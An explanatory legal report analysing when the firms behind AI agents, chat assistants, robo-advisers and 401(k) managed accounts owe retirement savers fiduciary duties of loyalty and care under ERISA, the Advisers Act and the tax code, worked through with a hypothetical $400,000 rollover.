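# Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care for AI agents that manage retirement savings

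## Retirement accounts, fiduciary duties and the agents now reaching them

A fiduciary is a person or firm legally bound to act for someone else's benefit within a defined relationship. Trustees, guardians and lawyers are fiduciaries. In the United States, so are many of those who advise on or manage other people's retirement savings, and they owe the saver two main duties, loyalty and care. Congress passed the two most important statutes in 1940 and 1974, and wrote both for people and firms.

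In 2026, AI agents began to do some of the same work. An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools, such as a brokerage account, with little human intervention. Several US brokers now let agents read customers' accounts and place trades. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe anyone a duty. Any duty would fall on the developer that trained the model, the deployer that offers the agent to savers, or the broker that holds the account, though conceivably none of them owes one.

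### The accounts and the people around them

A 401(k) is a retirement account inside a plan that an employer sets up. Part of each pay cheque goes into it, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. An individual retirement account, or IRA, is one that a person opens on their own. Either kind can be traditional or Roth. Savers generally pay no income tax on money they put into a traditional account, but they pay it on money they take out. With a Roth account, they pay income tax on the money they put in and generally pay none on withdrawals.

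Withdrawals from retirement accounts before the age of 59½ usually incur a 10% tax on top of any income tax, as Fortune's *Can Robinhood be trusted with retirement accounts* (2021) pointed out before the broker Robinhood offered such accounts. However, a worker who leaves an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can withdraw from that employer's 401(k) without the 10% tax. If they move the money to an IRA, they lose this exception, and the tax usually applies to withdrawals until they reach 59½.

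A 401(k) involves several parties. The employer chooses the menu of funds, usually a couple of dozen, and hires the other firms. A recordkeeper runs the website, tracks each worker's balance and carries out instructions. An investment adviser may help the employer pick the funds, advise the workers, or both. Each worker decides how much to contribute and which funds to hold. A worker who makes no choices normally ends up in a default fund the employer selected.

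An IRA has fewer fiduciaries than an employer plan. The saver opens the account at a broker, a bank or an advisory firm and can buy almost anything the firm sells. No employer has screened the choices or bargained over the fees. Some savers hire an adviser to manage the account, and others give the broker orders themselves.

Savers move money from a workplace plan to an IRA by a rollover, typically after changing jobs. In a direct rollover, the recordkeeper sends the balance to the IRA provider, and a move from a traditional 401(k) to a traditional IRA triggers no tax. If the recordkeeper pays the saver instead, it must withhold 20% for tax, and the saver has 60 days to deposit the full amount in the new account, using other money to replace the amount withheld. Annual IRA contributions are capped at $7,500 in 2026 (somewhat more from age 50), but rollovers do not count against that limit.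 A single rollover can therefore move more money than decades of contributions, and savers often make the decision only once or twice in a lifetime.

### What a fiduciary owes

Whether a firm is a fiduciary depends on what it does, so a firm can be a fiduciary for only part of its business. An employer acts as a fiduciary when it picks the funds in its 401(k), but not when it decides whether to offer one. A recordkeeper that only carries out instructions is usually not a fiduciary, and neither is a broker that only executes orders. Either may become one by giving advice, and the legal test for this differs by statute.

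The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary not to put their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the client's. Suppose an adviser can recommend either of two funds that track the same index, and the more expensive one pays the adviser a commission. Recommending that fund for the sake of the commission breaches the duty, even if the fund goes on to do well. Some laws permit such a conflict if the adviser fully discloses it and the client gives informed consent, while others forbid the arrangement unless an exemption applies.

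The duty of care requires an adviser to advise and act with the skill, inquiry and attention the task requires. The adviser has to find out about the client before recommending anything, and has to research the investments' costs, risks of loss and alternatives. Courts and regulators judge how the adviser did the work, based on the facts available at the time. They don't treat a loss in a falling market as a breach if the recommendation was well researched. They can find that a careless recommendation was a breach even if it turned out well for the saver.

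The form these duties take depends largely on the account. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), under which the duty of care is called prudence, governs most private workplace plans. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 (the Advisers Act) governs investment advisers whatever kind of account they advise on, and its main enforcer is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). ERISA's duties generally do not extend to an IRA that a person opens alone, but the tax code prohibits certain self-interested dealings there too. A rollover can therefore move savings from one legal regime to another.

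### Four ways software reaches the money

Automated help with retirement savings now comes in four main arrangements, which differ mostly in how much the software can do without approval. "Discretion" in the table is the legal term for authority to make investment decisions without the client approving each one.

| Arrangement | What the software does | Who approves each trade | Retirement money within reach |
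|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chat assistant with read-only access | Reads balances and holdings, answers questions, suggests | The saver, who trades elsewhere | Accounts the saver can link |
| B. Registered robo-adviser | Builds and rebalances a portfolio with discretion | Nobody, once the saver has signed up | IRAs held with the adviser |
| C. Saver's own agent connected to a broker | Reads accounts, drafts or places orders | The saver or nobody, depending on broker and settings | IRAs, where the broker allows it |
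| D. Automated managed account in a 401(k) | Chooses among the plan's funds with discretion | Nobody, once the saver is enrolled | The 401(k) itself |

Robo-advisers and managed accounts are older than language models and mostly run on fixed algorithms. They are not AI agents in the sense used here, but they belong in the comparison because regulators have years of experience with them and because they show what automated management looks like when a firm openly accepts responsibility for it.

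The chat assistant is the mildest case. On 15 May 2026 OpenAI released a preview of a personal finance feature in ChatGPT to US subscribers on its Pro tier, and on 25 June it added the cheaper Plus tier. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), savers link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to financial institutions. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything. It can connect to more than 12,000 institutions. Quartz lists Fidelity and Schwab among them, and both hold a great deal of retirement money. Savers can also tell the assistant about their goals and obligations, which it stores for later conversations.

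OpenAI says the feature does not replace professional financial advice. The company worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade the answers, and it reports that the default model scored 79 out of 100 on OpenAI's own benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks. That score combines results from many kinds of question, so it is weak evidence of how good the advice on a rollover would be. OpenAI also plans to work with partners such as the tax-software firm Intuit to let users go from a credit card recommendation to a submitted application inside ChatGPT.

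Anthropic has since followed with a personal finance feature for its assistant, which Bonifacic (2026) reported on 5 November in *Now Claude can help with your finances too*. The beta also works through Plaid and has no permission to move or invest money, according to Levytam (2026) in *Claude Adds Bank Account Connections for Personal Finance*. Workers are getting similar guidance through their employers. Cohen (2026), in *Candidly adds AI agents for Trump Accounts, workplace benefits*, reports that the benefits company Candidly has added AI advice on 401(k)s, including how to make the most of an employer's match. Candidly distributes its products through firms including the large recordkeepers Vanguard, Empower and TIAA.

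A robo-adviser usually has the saver fill in an online questionnaire, then invests the money and keeps the portfolio in balance for a percentage fee. Robinhood has run a similar automated service since 2025. By late April 2026 it had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets, according to The Information, or about $5,600 per customer. The company that runs the service is an SEC-registered investment adviser, so the Advisers Act's duties clearly apply to it.

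Robinhood also provides the best-known example of the saver's own agent. On 27 May 2026 it launched Agentic Trading, which lets a customer connect an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software. The customer opens and funds a separate account, and the agent trades only with the money in it. Robinhood (2026) gives the example of a long-term investor whose agent checks a portfolio for concentrated risks and then rebalances it. The agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and the customer gets a notification whenever it trades. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer is responsible for the results.

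Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, about one for every 400 customers. A Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers seemed to use them mainly for research, and that others were having agents compete to see which did better. People were mostly experimenting with money they had set aside for that purpose.

When the product launched, agents could trade only shares. *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026), a hands-on review dated 2 November, found that they could also trade options and crypto. On 29 September, Robinhood announced its own agents, which run inside its app on a model the customer picks. It has also added a setting that makes an agent wait for approval before each trade. The setting is on by default for Robinhood's own agents and off for outside ones.

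### Can an agent trade inside an IRA?

AI agents at Robinhood cannot trade in a customer's retirement account. The agent trades in an ordinary individual account, which, according to Finder, is not an IRA or any other retirement account. However, the access rules in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* let a connected agent read the positions, balances and order history of every account the customer holds there, including retirement accounts. The agent can therefore tell a saver what to buy in a Robinhood IRA, as a chat assistant could, but the saver has to place the order. That advice alone could matter, since Robinhood's retirement accounts held about $27.4 billion at the end of March 2026.

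Interactive Brokers sets a similar limit. Its standard connection lets an agent draft a trade that the customer then submits. On 21 October it introduced a mode in which the agent places orders on its own once the customer has approved at least ten of its drafts over two weeks. The company's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* lists retirement accounts among those ineligible for that mode.

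Public, a smaller broker, does allow it. On 31 March 2026 it began to offer built-in agents, and its help page *Agents* confirms that they work in IRAs, subject to the usual limits on what an IRA may hold. The customer describes a strategy in ordinary language, answers the agent's questions and approves a plan. The agent then acts whenever the plan's conditions are met. Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure* warns that the firm will not alert the customer before a transaction or wait for confirmation. The agents can also move money between a customer's Public accounts, for example to sweep spare cash into a high-yield cash account.

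Here the broker supplies the agent, so this is a variant of the third arrangement. The evidence is somewhat less clear for an agent the saver brings from outside. Public's *How to Trade Stocks, Options and Crypto Using Claude* advertises trading in traditional and Roth IRAs and explains how to direct Claude to use one. But Glama's *Public.com MCP Server*, a directory entry for the connecting software, includes the words "only non-IRA" in its description of the tool that reads a customer's portfolio. An outside agent may therefore be able to place orders in an IRA without seeing everything the account already holds, which is worse than having no access.

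Such connections are still new. Inskip tested 14 brokers and found official connections at seven. Fidelity had none. Schwab's chief executive said in October that the firm was planning one for checking balances and doing research, but not for moving money.

The fourth arrangement is the managed account, which operates inside a 401(k). The employer selects a provider and offers the service to workers, or in some plans enrols them by default. The provider has discretion over each enrolled worker's balance and divides it among the funds on the plan's menu. It relies mainly on data the recordkeeper already has, such as age, salary and contribution rate, along with anything the worker adds, and it usually charges a percentage of the balance. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the employer, not the saver, chooses the provider, and the employer has fiduciary duties of its own.

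### A saver with $400,000

The arrangements can be compared using one example. A saver aged 58 has $400,000 in a former employer's 401(k) and asks an agent whether to roll it over and how to invest it. The agent proposes an IRA portfolio with 30% ($120,000) in cash at a bank affiliated with the vendor, the company that supplies the agent and can gain from its recommendations. The remaining $280,000 would go into other investments. The example does not specify when the saver left the job, what the old plan charges, or what other savings or debts the saver has.

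Some kinds of software could carry out more of the proposal than others. A chat assistant could only recommend it. A robo-adviser could invest the money once it had arrived in an IRA under its management. The saver's own agent could place the trades at Public but not at Robinhood. A managed account could not carry out the proposal, because its authority covers only money inside the plan. In every case, the saver would normally have to instruct the old plan's recordkeeper to release the $400,000 for the rollover.

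## When the firm behind an agent becomes a fiduciary

Definitions that Congress and the Labor Department wrote decades ago determine whether anyone owes the saver with $400,000 a duty of loyalty or care. Under the Advisers Act, a firm's status depends on the business it is in, while under ERISA it depends on the firm's relationship with a particular account. A firm that answers a saver's question can therefore be a fiduciary under one law but not the other, even though the answer is the same.

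### A business of advising on securities

The U.S. Code defines an investment adviser as any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or about whether to invest in, buy or sell them. The definition also covers anyone who issues analyses or reports on securities for pay as part of a regular business. A "person" here means a human being or a company, so only the firms behind an agent, not the agent itself, can be advisers. A firm that meets the definition and isn't excluded owes its clients duties of loyalty and care under the Investment Advisers Act.

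Compensation is usually easy to show. OpenAI, for example, put its finance feature in paid subscriptions. A firm that offered its agent for free but earned money from the accounts the agent recommended would also have trouble arguing that it received no compensation, although the Act does not define the term.

The advice has to concern securities, which include shares, bonds and options. An ordinary bank deposit generally isn't a security, so a firm that only told the saver to keep $120,000 in a bank account might fall outside the Act. But to carry out the agent's proposal, the saver would normally have to sell the funds in the old 401(k) and buy $280,000 of other investments, which would almost certainly include securities.

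Most of the dispute would be about the word "business". A developer can point out that it sells access to a general-purpose model, which answers questions about shares just as it answers questions about cooking. That argument is reasonably good for a bare chatbot, but it gets weaker once the company builds a finance feature, connects it to brokerage accounts and has professionals grade the advice. A robo-adviser firm cannot make the argument because its only business is investment advice.

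A broker is excluded from the definition of investment adviser if its advice is "solely incidental" to its business as a broker and it receives no special compensation for the advice. Robinhood has little need for this exclusion when a customer brings an outside agent, because it can deny giving any advice. The exclusion matters more for Public, which supplies the agent itself. A separate fee for the agent could count as special compensation. Even without a fee, months of automated portfolio management are hard to describe as incidental to executing trades. A broker that stays within the exclusion must still follow Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule on recommendations to retail customers.

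### Newsletters, and why a chat assistant is different

The developer of a chat assistant might also claim the exclusion for publishers, which covers the publisher of a bona fide newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's funds. He kept publishing investment newsletters, the largest of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. All eight justices who took part agreed that he could publish. Five held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion for publishers, so Lowe was not an investment adviser. The other three thought he was one, and sided with him only because banning the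 newsletters would violate the First Amendment.

The majority concluded that Congress had meant to regulate people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Lowe's newsletters recommended particular shares, but made the same recommendations to every subscriber. The majority took "bona fide" to mean genuine, which excluded promotion by someone with a stake in the shares, and "general and regular" to exclude bulletins timed to market events. In a footnote, the Supreme Court said the SEC had not established that Lowe had authority over subscribers' funds, that they had delegated investment decisions to him, or that he had dealt with them individually about their investments. A lower court had already barred him from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not challenge its ban on a hotline for personal advice.

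An assistant that gives everyone the same overview of rollovers is somewhat like a newsletter. Once it reads a saver's balances and remembers their goals, its answers are much more like the individual letters that Lowe could not send. An agent that places trades also has authority over the money and makes decisions with it, so all the facts missing from Lowe's case would be present.

A developer could reply that the majority had "person-to-person relationships" in mind and that no person writes an agent's answers. This reply seems weak because the Court was concerned that personal advice creates opportunities for fraud and overreaching, and software that knows a saver's finances creates them too. Still, the justices had no reason to consider such software in 1985, and a developer would surely also raise the First Amendment.

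Even if the vendor gave every customer the same advice, it might lose the exclusion because the bank in the saver's example is its affiliate. The majority presumed that a genuine publication would contain disinterested commentary, and advice to put 30% of a retirement account into the vendor's own affiliate is not disinterested.

### Registration for internet-only advisers

An adviser generally has to register with either the SEC or the states. In 1996, Congress divided advisers between them by how much money a firm manages. Firms with less than $25 million normally register with the states, and since 2010 so have most firms with between $25 million and $100 million. The rule suits a local office with a few dozen clients better than a company whose assistant only gives advice, which may manage no money yet have clients in every state.

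In 2002 the SEC created an exemption for firms like this, which lets an internet adviser register federally whatever its size. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet* (2024) tightened the conditions, so a firm must now advise all its clients only through an interactive website that is operational at all times. It can no longer advise even fewer than 15 clients by other means, as the earlier rule allowed. The amendments took effect on 8 July 2024, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply, according to Stradley Ronon's *Narrowing the Gap*. K&L Gates' *The SEC Limits the Internet Adviser Exemption* (2024) explains that a mobile app or similar digital platform can count as the website if it serves more than one client.

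The number of firms relying solely on the exemption grew from about 107 at the end of 2015 to 261 in June 2023. SEC examiners found that nearly half of the firms they examined were not eligible. Some had no interactive website, and others had staff who expanded on the software's advice. A vendor whose agent does all the advising can therefore use the exemption, but one that lets human planners step in on difficult rollovers would need another basis for federal registration, even though the planners might well improve the advice.

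A firm that fails to register is still subject to the Act. Justice Byron White, writing for the three justices in the minority on the statutory question, pointed out that several of the Act's provisions apply to every investment adviser, registered or not.

### Control and paid advice under ERISA

Under ERISA, a firm can become a fiduciary by controlling a plan's assets or by giving paid investment advice about them. Control is the simpler case. A managed account provider controls the balances it manages, so it is a fiduciary for them.

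Advice takes more analysis. The regulation, reprinted in the Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026), starts from a recommendation about securities or other property. A paid firm that makes one and also has discretion over the plan's purchases and sales, directly or through an affiliate, is a fiduciary. A paid firm without discretion is one only if it meets all of the five-part test, which dates from 1975:

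1. The firm advises on the value of securities or other property, or recommends investing in, buying or selling them.
2. It does so on a regular basis.
3. It does so under a mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding with the plan or a plan fiduciary.
4. Under that understanding, the advice will serve as a primary basis for investment decisions.
5. Under that understanding, the firm will tailor the advice to the plan's particular needs.

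The payment can be direct or indirect, so a vendor might meet that condition through a subscription or through what its affiliated bank earns on the saver's cash. The understanding can be "written or otherwise", so a disclaimer in the terms of service is evidence against an understanding but may not settle the matter if the firm and the saver act as though the advice will guide decisions.

The regulation also protects a broker that merely executes a plan fiduciary's orders, unless that fiduciary is the broker itself or its affiliate. Each order must specify the security, the quantity, a price range and a period of no more than five business days, with slightly different terms for mutual funds. An agent could easily produce orders in this form. A standing instruction to rebalance whenever a portfolio drifts would not qualify, because it leaves the price and timing open. A broker acting on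 such an instruction does not automatically become a fiduciary, but it cannot rely on this protection.

### How one-off rollover advice fell outside the test

The Labor Department has tried for more than 15 years to widen the five-part test, particularly to cover advice on rollovers, according to the law firm Proskauer. It published its latest attempt, the Retirement Security Rule, on 25 April 2024. Industry groups sued in two federal courts in Texas, which put the rule on hold on 25 and 26 July 2024, before it took effect. The department later dropped its appeal, and the appeals court dismissed the case on 28 November 2025. The Texas courts entered final judgments against the rule on 12 and 17 March 2026. In a notice published on 20 March and effective on 20 April, the department removed the rule from the federal regulations and restored the 1975 wording, including the five-part test, which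 had continued to apply in practice.

An earlier attempt had kept the test's wording but changed how the department interpreted it. In December 2020 the department adopted an exemption that lets advisers accept some otherwise forbidden payments, and used the preamble to reinterpret "regular basis". Under the new reading, a first recommendation to move a 401(k) into an IRA could satisfy the requirement if the adviser expected to keep advising the saver about the IRA (Groom Law Group, 2026). The department repeated this interpretation in FAQs in April 2021.

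Two federal courts rejected that reading as inconsistent with the test. On 13 February 2023, a court in Florida vacated the policy behind the 2021 answer. On 9 July 2025, a court in Texas vacated the parts of the preamble that interpreted the test. In its March 2026 notice, the department treats the whole preamble as vacated but leaves the exemption's conditions in force.

In a 2005 letter to Deseret Mutual Benefit Administrators, the department said that advice to roll over was generally not investment advice under the test. It withdrew the letter in the 2020 preamble but has now abandoned that preamble, and Groom lists the letter's status as something the department may need to clarify. If the letter is valid guidance again, even a firm that has advised a saver for years might not be a fiduciary when it recommends a rollover.

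The Department of Labor is unlikely to close the gap soon. In a press release on 18 March, the department (2026) said it had no current plans for further rulemaking, though it might issue guidance. Daniel Aronowitz, the responsible assistant secretary, objected that the 2024 rule had covered brokers and insurance agents who had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with the saver. He added that the SEC and state regulators would continue to regulate them. Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026) likewise describes one-time recommendations, including rollovers, as governed by frameworks such as Regulation Best Interest. That regulation covers human brokers, but a developer that is not a broker, and that denies being an investment adviser, may not answer to the SEC or state regulators for the same advice.

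### The same definition for an IRA, with fewer duties

The tax code defines a fiduciary to an IRA in the same way that ERISA defines a fiduciary to a plan, and the five-part test applies with the IRA's owner in place of the plan. But for an IRA that a person opens alone, fiduciary status brings only the tax code's rules on self-interested dealings, known as prohibited transactions, and not ERISA's duties of loyalty and prudence.

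A vendor that became a fiduciary to the saver's IRA and steered $120,000 to its own affiliate could break those rules. It would not break them by carelessly choosing a bad fund if it had nothing to gain from the choice. The saver would then need to find a duty of care elsewhere, most likely in the Advisers Act, so the vendor's status under that Act matters more after a rollover than before it.

### The four arrangements at each gate

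The table applies these tests to the four arrangements. It has two rows for the saver's own agent because the analysis depends on whether the broker supplies the agent.

| Arrangement | In the business of advising on securities? | Publisher or broker exclusion? | Control of retirement money? | Five-part test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chat assistant with read-only access | Arguable; likelier for a dedicated finance feature | Publisher exclusion plausible for general answers, weak once the assistant reads accounts | No | Repeated personal advice could meet it; the mutual understanding is hardest to show |
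| B. Registered robo-adviser | Yes | No | Yes, over the IRA | Not needed, because the firm has discretion |
| C. Outside agent connected to a broker | Developer: arguable, as in A. Broker: probably not, if it only executes | Developer: publisher exclusion weak | Unsettled where the agent trades without approval | As in A for the developer |
| C. Agent supplied by the broker | Probably | Broker exclusion, if the advice is solely incidental and earns no special compensation | Probably, if the agent chooses the trades | Matters only if the broker lacks discretion |
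| D. Managed account in a 401(k) | Yes | No | Yes, over the 401(k) | Not needed, because the firm has discretion |

The fiduciary is usually easy to identify for robo-advisers and managed accounts, because a firm has agreed to run the money. It is harder to identify for outside agents, because the developer's model picks the trades but the saver chose the agent, wrote the instructions and gave it access. The developer can argue that the saver controls the account and merely uses a tool, much as investors have long used trading software. This argument is convincing if the saver approves each order, but less so if the saver never considered the investment and learns of the trade from a notification afterwards.

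For outside agents, this is mostly a question about the future, because Robinhood and Interactive Brokers do not let agents trade on their own in IRAs. Public's agents already do. Public's fiduciary status would depend partly on how specific a plan the saver had approved. A plan to buy $500 of a named fund each month would leave the agent almost nothing to decide, while a plan to keep the account suitably balanced for retirement would leave it most of the decisions.

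### One question, or a year of advice

Suppose the saver asks a subscription chat assistant about the $400,000 once, reads its proposal and never returns. The proposal probably meets the first part of the five-part test because it involves selling the old plan's funds, though the 2005 letter casts some doubt on this. The advice may also be individualised, if the assistant has read the balance and considered the saver's age. But the assistant did not give advice on a regular basis, so the vendor isn't a fiduciary under ERISA or the tax code, even though the saver may never make a larger financial decision.

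Now suppose the saver linked the 401(k) to the assistant a year ago and told it their retirement goals. Every month since, the assistant has suggested how to divide the balance among the plan's funds, and the saver has usually followed the suggestions. Then the saver asks about a rollover. The advice has been regular, individual and about the plan's own assets. The advice only needs to be "a" primary basis for decisions, so the saver could have consulted other sources too. The vendor would probably cite its terms of service to deny any mutual understanding. The saver could point to the stored goals, the monthly suggestions and the vendor's advertising. The saver would have a decent case, though a court could go either way, and the 2005 letter might still give the vendor a defence on the rollover itself.

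The timing of a vendor's advice matters as much as the amount. If the saver rolled over the money after a single conversation and then took monthly advice on the IRA, the vendor could become a fiduciary to the IRA, subject only to the tax code's limited duties. The rollover recommendation would remain one-off advice about the 401(k). Under the department's 2020 reading, which the courts rejected, the later advice could have brought that recommendation within the test.

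The Advisers Act has no comparable gap. It requires the firm to be in the business of advising, but it covers clients who ask only one question. For these savers, the Act is therefore the main source of a fiduciary duty, if the vendor meets its definition of an adviser.

The five-part test also gives vendors an incentive to make their assistants less useful. A good adviser would ask for the facts the example leaves out, such as the old plan's charges, and the answers would make the advice more individualized. An assistant that asked nothing, remembered nothing and told users not to rely on it would be less useful, but its vendor would be less likely to owe the saver fiduciary duties.

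### What officials have left open

Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, raised some of these questions on 3 February 2026 in a speech to the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body. He imagined an agent, trained on a fund's offering documents, that would answer investors' questions in plain English. Tunstall's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (2026) reports that Daly wondered whether such a model would count as marketing, whether it would have to register as an investment adviser and how the SEC would supervise it. He considered the problems "solvable" but announced no rules. He invited firms to propose pilot programmes or request no-action letters, according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). In a no-action letter, SEC staff state that they would not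 recommend enforcement against a particular plan.

Daly's hypothetical agent would do less than any of the four arrangements. It would explain one company's funds but wouldn't read an investor's accounts or place trades. If its status is uncertain, the status of an agent that recommends a whole retirement portfolio is even less certain.

On 23 June 2026, eight House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent 13 questions about trading by AI agents to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. In their letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), they note that brokers deny in their disclosures that they control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect. In question 7, they ask when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or associated person. In question 8, they ask whether agents, or the people who provide or control them,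 will have to act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts, keep records or take on fiduciary duties. Under the Advisers Act, the part of question 7 that needs an answer is when a developer would have to register.

The members of Congress asked for written replies by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have replied publicly. The best evidence is a personal blog post, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), which reports that a search on 13 August found no response. The SEC could have replied privately or later. Its rulemaking agenda, released on 7 July, has 38 possible items, and Simpson Thacher's *SEC Watch* (2026) does not include AI agents among the main areas it highlights. In October, the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

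## What loyalty requires under each law

Suppose the vendor that advised the saver with $400,000 is a fiduciary, and its affiliated bank will profit from the $120,000 in cash. The Advisers Act generally lets the vendor recommend that bank if it fully explains the conflict and the saver agrees. Under ERISA and the tax code, the saver's agreement is not enough to permit the recommendation.

### The newsletter that sold what it recommended

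The Advisers Act bans any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client, but it has no general list of conflicts that advisers must avoid. Courts have derived much of the duty of loyalty from the wording of that ban. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963).

Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. On six occasions in 1960, the firm bought shares, recommended them in the report as a long-term investment, and sold its own holding at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It did not tell subscribers about these trades. The SEC sought an injunction requiring the firm to disclose such dealings in future. Two lower courts ruled against the SEC because they read "fraud" in its technical sense and required proof of more than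 nondisclosure, such as an intent to injure subscribers.

The Supreme Court reversed, with one dissent. Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote that Congress had meant to "eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest" that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that was not disinterested. The SEC therefore did not have to prove intent or injury. The firm argued that it had honestly believed in its recommendations, but Goldberg answered that neither the SEC nor the courts should have to "separate the mental urges" of an adviser.

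That reasoning suits AI agents well because the Court's test does not depend on motive, and nobody can reliably read a language model's motives, if it has any. A conflict exists when the adviser stands to gain from one recommendation over another, and the vendor's contracts and accounts will show whether it does. The vendor could not defend itself by proving that its engineers never told the agent to favour the bank.

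But the SEC had asked only for disclosure, and the Court went no further. Some advisers had argued that a firm should never trade for itself in securities that interest its clients, but Goldberg declined to decide the point.

### How specific a disclosure must be

The SEC explained the duty more fully in a Federal Register (2019) interpretation that expressly covers robo-advisers. Under it, an adviser must eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them specifically enough for a client to understand each one and decide whether to accept it.

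Telling clients that an adviser has "conflicts" is too vague. Saying that it "may" have a conflict is inadequate if the conflict already exists, though an adviser can properly use "may" for a conflict that could reasonably arise later. A list of every conceivable conflict is also inadequate if it obscures the real ones. Retail clients generally need more explanation than institutions.

A line in the vendor's terms such as "we may receive compensation from affiliates" would therefore fail. The vendor would come much closer to passing if it told the saver that its group owns the bank, what interest the bank pays, roughly what the bank earns on $120,000, and what rates the saver could get elsewhere.

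The SEC requires an adviser's disclosure to put the client in a position to understand a conflict of interest, but it does not require the adviser to check that each client has understood. The client can then consent implicitly, for instance by staying with the adviser. But an adviser cannot rely on consent if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that the client did not understand the conflict. This limit could matter more for an agent than for a printed brochure, because the vendor's own chat logs would record the misunderstanding if a saver wrote "good, I'd like an independent bank".

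Some conflicts are too complex or extensive to explain adequately, especially to retail clients. The adviser should then eliminate the conflict, or reduce it until a client can give informed consent. Even valid consent does not release the adviser from acting in the client's best interest. Even if the saver accepts the affiliated bank, holding 30% in cash could still be bad advice.

Clients cannot waive the whole duty. They can agree to a narrower service, such as a single financial plan for a one-time fee, and the duty then covers that service. But a term stating that the adviser is not a fiduciary, or waiving all conflicts at once, is inconsistent with the Act however sophisticated the client is. The SEC reasons that the Act voids any provision waiving compliance with it. Its interpretation also quotes the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, according to which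 people can weigh the risks of a specific transaction but cannot foresee how an agent will exploit a release from loyalty given in advance. This argument applies at least as strongly to software whose developer cannot fully predict its behaviour.

A vendor that meets the definition of an investment adviser therefore cannot escape the duty by denying it in the terms of service.

Enforcement may be narrower than the SEC's 2019 interpretation. According to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that advisers need to disclose only material conflicts, judged against the "total mix" of information available to investors. The law firm adds that the SEC under Paul Atkins has based all but one of its fiduciary cases on the disclosure duty from *Capital Gains* rather than on the broader 2019 interpretation.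 An affiliate's profit on nearly a third of someone's retirement savings is probably material, but a slight bias across thousands of small trades might not be.

### ERISA begins with a ban

ERISA's exclusive-purpose rule requires a fiduciary to act solely in the interest of a plan's participants and beneficiaries, and only to provide benefits and pay the plan's reasonable expenses. Section 406 (29 U.S.C. § 1106) reinforces this general rule with specific bans.

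Some of the bans concern dealings between the plan and a "party in interest", a category that includes the employer and the plan's service providers. A fiduciary must not cause the plan to trade with such a party, lend to it or obtain services from it, if the fiduciary knows or should know that the transaction does this. The self-dealing bans cover the fiduciary's own loyalties. A fiduciary must not:

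- deal with the plan's assets in its own interest, as a vendor would by steering a worker's cash to its own bank for profit;
- act in a transaction for a party whose interests are adverse to the plan's, as a vendor would if its agent bought a bond for the worker while also representing the seller;
- take payment for itself from someone dealing with the plan in connection with the transaction, as a vendor would if a fund company paid it for each purchase.

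The self-dealing bans omit the words "knows or should know", so a vendor would find it harder to argue that it didn't know which options its model favored. The bans also don't mention consent, so a worker who clicks "I agree" does not make the transaction lawful, even after reading a perfect disclosure.

Section 406, read literally, would stop a plan from paying its own recordkeeper, because the recordkeeper is a party in interest. Congress therefore wrote a long list of exemptions, and the U.S. Code's *Exemptions from prohibited transactions* lets the Labor Secretary grant more, with or without conditions. One statutory exemption covers advice from certain computer models. Another covers some deposits at a bank that is a fiduciary, if they earn reasonable interest and the plan or an independent fiduciary expressly authorises them. The deposit exemption may not fit the saver's example, where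 the vendor gives the advice and the bank is only its affiliate.

A vendor can avoid most self-dealing problems by charging the same fee whatever it recommends and accepting no payments from anyone else. But it still has a financial interest in recommending a rollover if its fee is a percentage of the IRA and it earns nothing while the money stays in the 401(k).

### A tax in place of a lawsuit for loyalty

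The tax code has a similar list for IRAs. The U.S. Code's *Tax on prohibited transactions* also bans a fiduciary from dealing with the account's income or assets "in his own interests or for his own account". The tax code has no counterpart to ERISA's ban on acting for an adverse party.

The penalty is an excise tax of 15% of the "amount involved" for each year, or part of a year, until the parties correct the transaction or the taxable period otherwise ends. If they fail to correct it in time, a further tax of 100% applies. The U.S. Code imposes these taxes on those who took part in the transaction, except a fiduciary "acting only as such". A vendor that profited from its own advice would have difficulty claiming this exception.

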